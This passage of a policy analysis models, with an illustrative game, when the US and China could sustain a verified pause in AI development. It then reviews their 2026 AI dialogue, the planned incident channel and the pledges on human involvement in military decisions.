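To see whether both governments would keep to a pause, Gan sets out a game with these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| **It advances and its rival never responds** | 3.2 |
| **Both pause** | 2.5 |
| **Both race** | 1.0 |
| **It keeps waiting while its rival advances** | 0.6 |

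Gan chose the values behind these payoffs to illustrate the method and did not estimate them. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

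This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the countries need monitoring. Let m be the rate at which inspectors detect a secret advance, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. A cheat escapes detection within the window with probability e^(−mw). If the inspectors catch it in time, its rival restarts and each gets 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

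2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw), or mw ≥ 0.383.

Each country also has to agree to pay for the inspections, which cost each of them 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. If either refuses, they race and each gets 1.0, so neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause instead of a race. That limits m to 0.056. For both conditions to hold, the response window has to be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

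With a 12-month window, inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time to deter cheating, and the inspections reduce each country's payoff by 0.86. But this deters only a government that judges its chances correctly. One that misjudged them and cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

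### Why the agreement gets harder to keep

During a joint pause, the gap in capability between the two countries stays the same, but both keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that breaks the agreement late in the pause can therefore do more research each month than one that breaks it early, so it reaches the level at which the leader paused sooner. That leaves less time to respond, so inspectors have to work faster to deter cheating, which costs more.

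| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| **12** | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| **18** | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| **24** | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, and the agreement can no longer hold after that. The visible gap has not changed, so a government that watched only its lead would see no warning.

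The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and how quickly a government can respond. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its own development after discovering a breach, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Cooperation also ends at month 10.9 if computing power grows faster, doubling every three months.

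The governments can also extend the agreement by committing the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and checking that it complies. This makes a joint pause safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries will give up more to preserve it and gain less by breaking it. In Gan's example, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5.

All of these dates fall well short of the five-year pause in Plan A. A limit on new chips would address the cause more directly, because in the model the response window shrinks only when computing power grows. If neither country added computing power, the window would stay the same. But adding none would be a much larger concession, since the same chips also serve ordinary customers.

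An agreement is harder to police when the two countries are closely matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which is too little time for an agreement to work at the original cost of monitoring. If the two have equal capability, any secret advance puts one ahead at once, and an agreement can work only if a decisive lead has to be large. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead to be decisively ahead, but no agreement is possible at that monitoring cost if six months is enough. So if the United States expects China to close the gap in computing power, it has a reason to negotiate sooner.

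An agreement can also fail because the danger is too great. It depends on a threat to restart development after a breach, but when a race is extremely dangerous, a government may prefer to let the cheating country win. With the scenario's risks, including the 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, Gan finds that this threat is not believable until safety research has continued for 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. When the risk is much lower, a joint pause gains each country too little to justify the inspections.

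The 18.9 months should therefore not be treated as a forecast. The calculation also assumes that passing the point where the leader stopped settles the race, even though a leader that waits 36 months can still finish first. The more reliable lesson is that restraint depends on how quickly each side can see what the other is doing. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back together only if hidden progress soon comes to light.

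### When inspection gives away secrets

Gan's monitoring cost covers money and staff, but not the security risk of being inspected. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector confirming that a data centre is not training a forbidden model might also learn where it is, what it does for the army or how its owner trains its models.

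Suppose that, in the game, each country loses 0.3 in security by admitting inspectors, however many inspections take place. Each will then pay at most 1.2 for monitoring, the shortest workable window rises to 8.6 months, and cooperation ends after about 12 months instead of 18.9. If the security loss is above 0.64, the countries cannot reach an agreement.

Inspections could also leave the leader less time to respond if a follower later broke the agreement, because a follower that had learned the leader's methods during inspections would catch up faster. Technical methods that confirm how much computing power a data centre is using, without revealing the work itself, would reduce this risk as well as saving on staff and travel.

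The objection is weaker for facts that a rival can already observe. A large data centre is difficult to hide from satellites, and chip makers know roughly how many advanced chips they sell. Governments could start by declaring large sites and chip purchases, which reveals little, before they consider letting foreigners inspect training records. But declarations would miss computing power at undeclared sites, including data centres in third countries where the two rivals' firms rent capacity.

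Earlier arms control suggests that an agreement needs more than information to hold. Gan cites an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters militarily, and having a countermeasure ready in time. For AI, governments would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a forbidden advance, because a more efficient training method can make a model more capable without more chips.

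### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that officials held a first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

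During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China and the United States agreed to resume their dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, officials held the first dialogue of Trump's second term, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At that month's summit in Washington, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

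The Washington summit produced plans for a communication channel for AI incidents and for another round of talks by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House announced the same two steps. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what notice each side owes the other.

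The two accounts even use different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and described a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese government's version, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, has a channel for "AI incidents". Trump uses the new term for AI in general, so the difference may be harmless. It would matter in a binding agreement, because a limit on superintelligence and a limit on AI could cover very different systems.

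In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. The evidence for this agreement is thin, and what the guardrails would require is unknown.

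The most specific claim concerns military AI. In an interview the day after the summit, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, but he also described the agreement as covering any "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These commitments differ, because a drone that picks its own target might break a rule on every military decision without being a major operation. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

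| Agreement | What the other side can check | What is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular dialogue** | Whether officials attend | Any limit on developing AI |
| **Incident channel** | Whether someone answers | A definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it |
| **Minimum guardrails** | Nothing until the governments publish terms | The terms themselves |
| **Human involvement in military decisions** | Very little, since an attack looks the same either way | Definitions of "major" and "involved", and a way to investigate |

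These agreements need little enforcement, which helps explain why the governments could reach them. Neither wants a war to start because a machine misread a radar signal, so each has reason to keep humans in control of major attacks even if the other does not. An incident channel is useful to both if each fears the other will mistake an accident for an attack. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

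The channel could also help a later agreement on development. Inspectors in Gan's game never raise a false alarm, but real ones would, and a government that mistook a permitted experiment for a breach might restart the race. A trusted channel would let its rival explain first. But a government may not want to report its own accidents, because they reveal what its systems can do and how well it controls them. Without a duty to report, a government couldn't tell whether its rival's silence meant that no accident had happened or that the rival was hiding one.

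A pause would need much more. The published accounts of the summits do not mention limits on training, declarations of computing power, inspections or an agreed response to a breach. The two governments have so far met none of the requirements in Gan's game. They have only begun to build contacts through which officials might negotiate such terms.

American policy also points away from joint limits. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions, but that American labs must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The November chip rule, which Washington issued in the week of the Shenzhen summit, could make a pause easier to police by slowing China's own research. But it also gives China more reason to build its own chips, which inspectors would find harder to trace than chips from American companies. Bessent reported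 few Chinese orders for the best chip Nvidia can sell in China under licence.

The Trump administration opposes global rules on AI too. In September 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. That position does not rule out an agreement with China alone, which would include the two countries that matter most to a race at the frontier. But a government that objects to outside control of its AI industry may object more strongly to Chinese inspectors in its data centres.

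The talks may at least be making cooperation more regular. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Frequent meetings allow each side to respond quickly if the other breaks its word. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they have extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027. Much of the goodwill is also personal. In Shenzhen Trump said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September working groups as an attempt to make relations last beyond the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That matters, as the loss of the Geneva channel shows, because a government that expects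 the next president to drop an agreement has less reason to keep it now.
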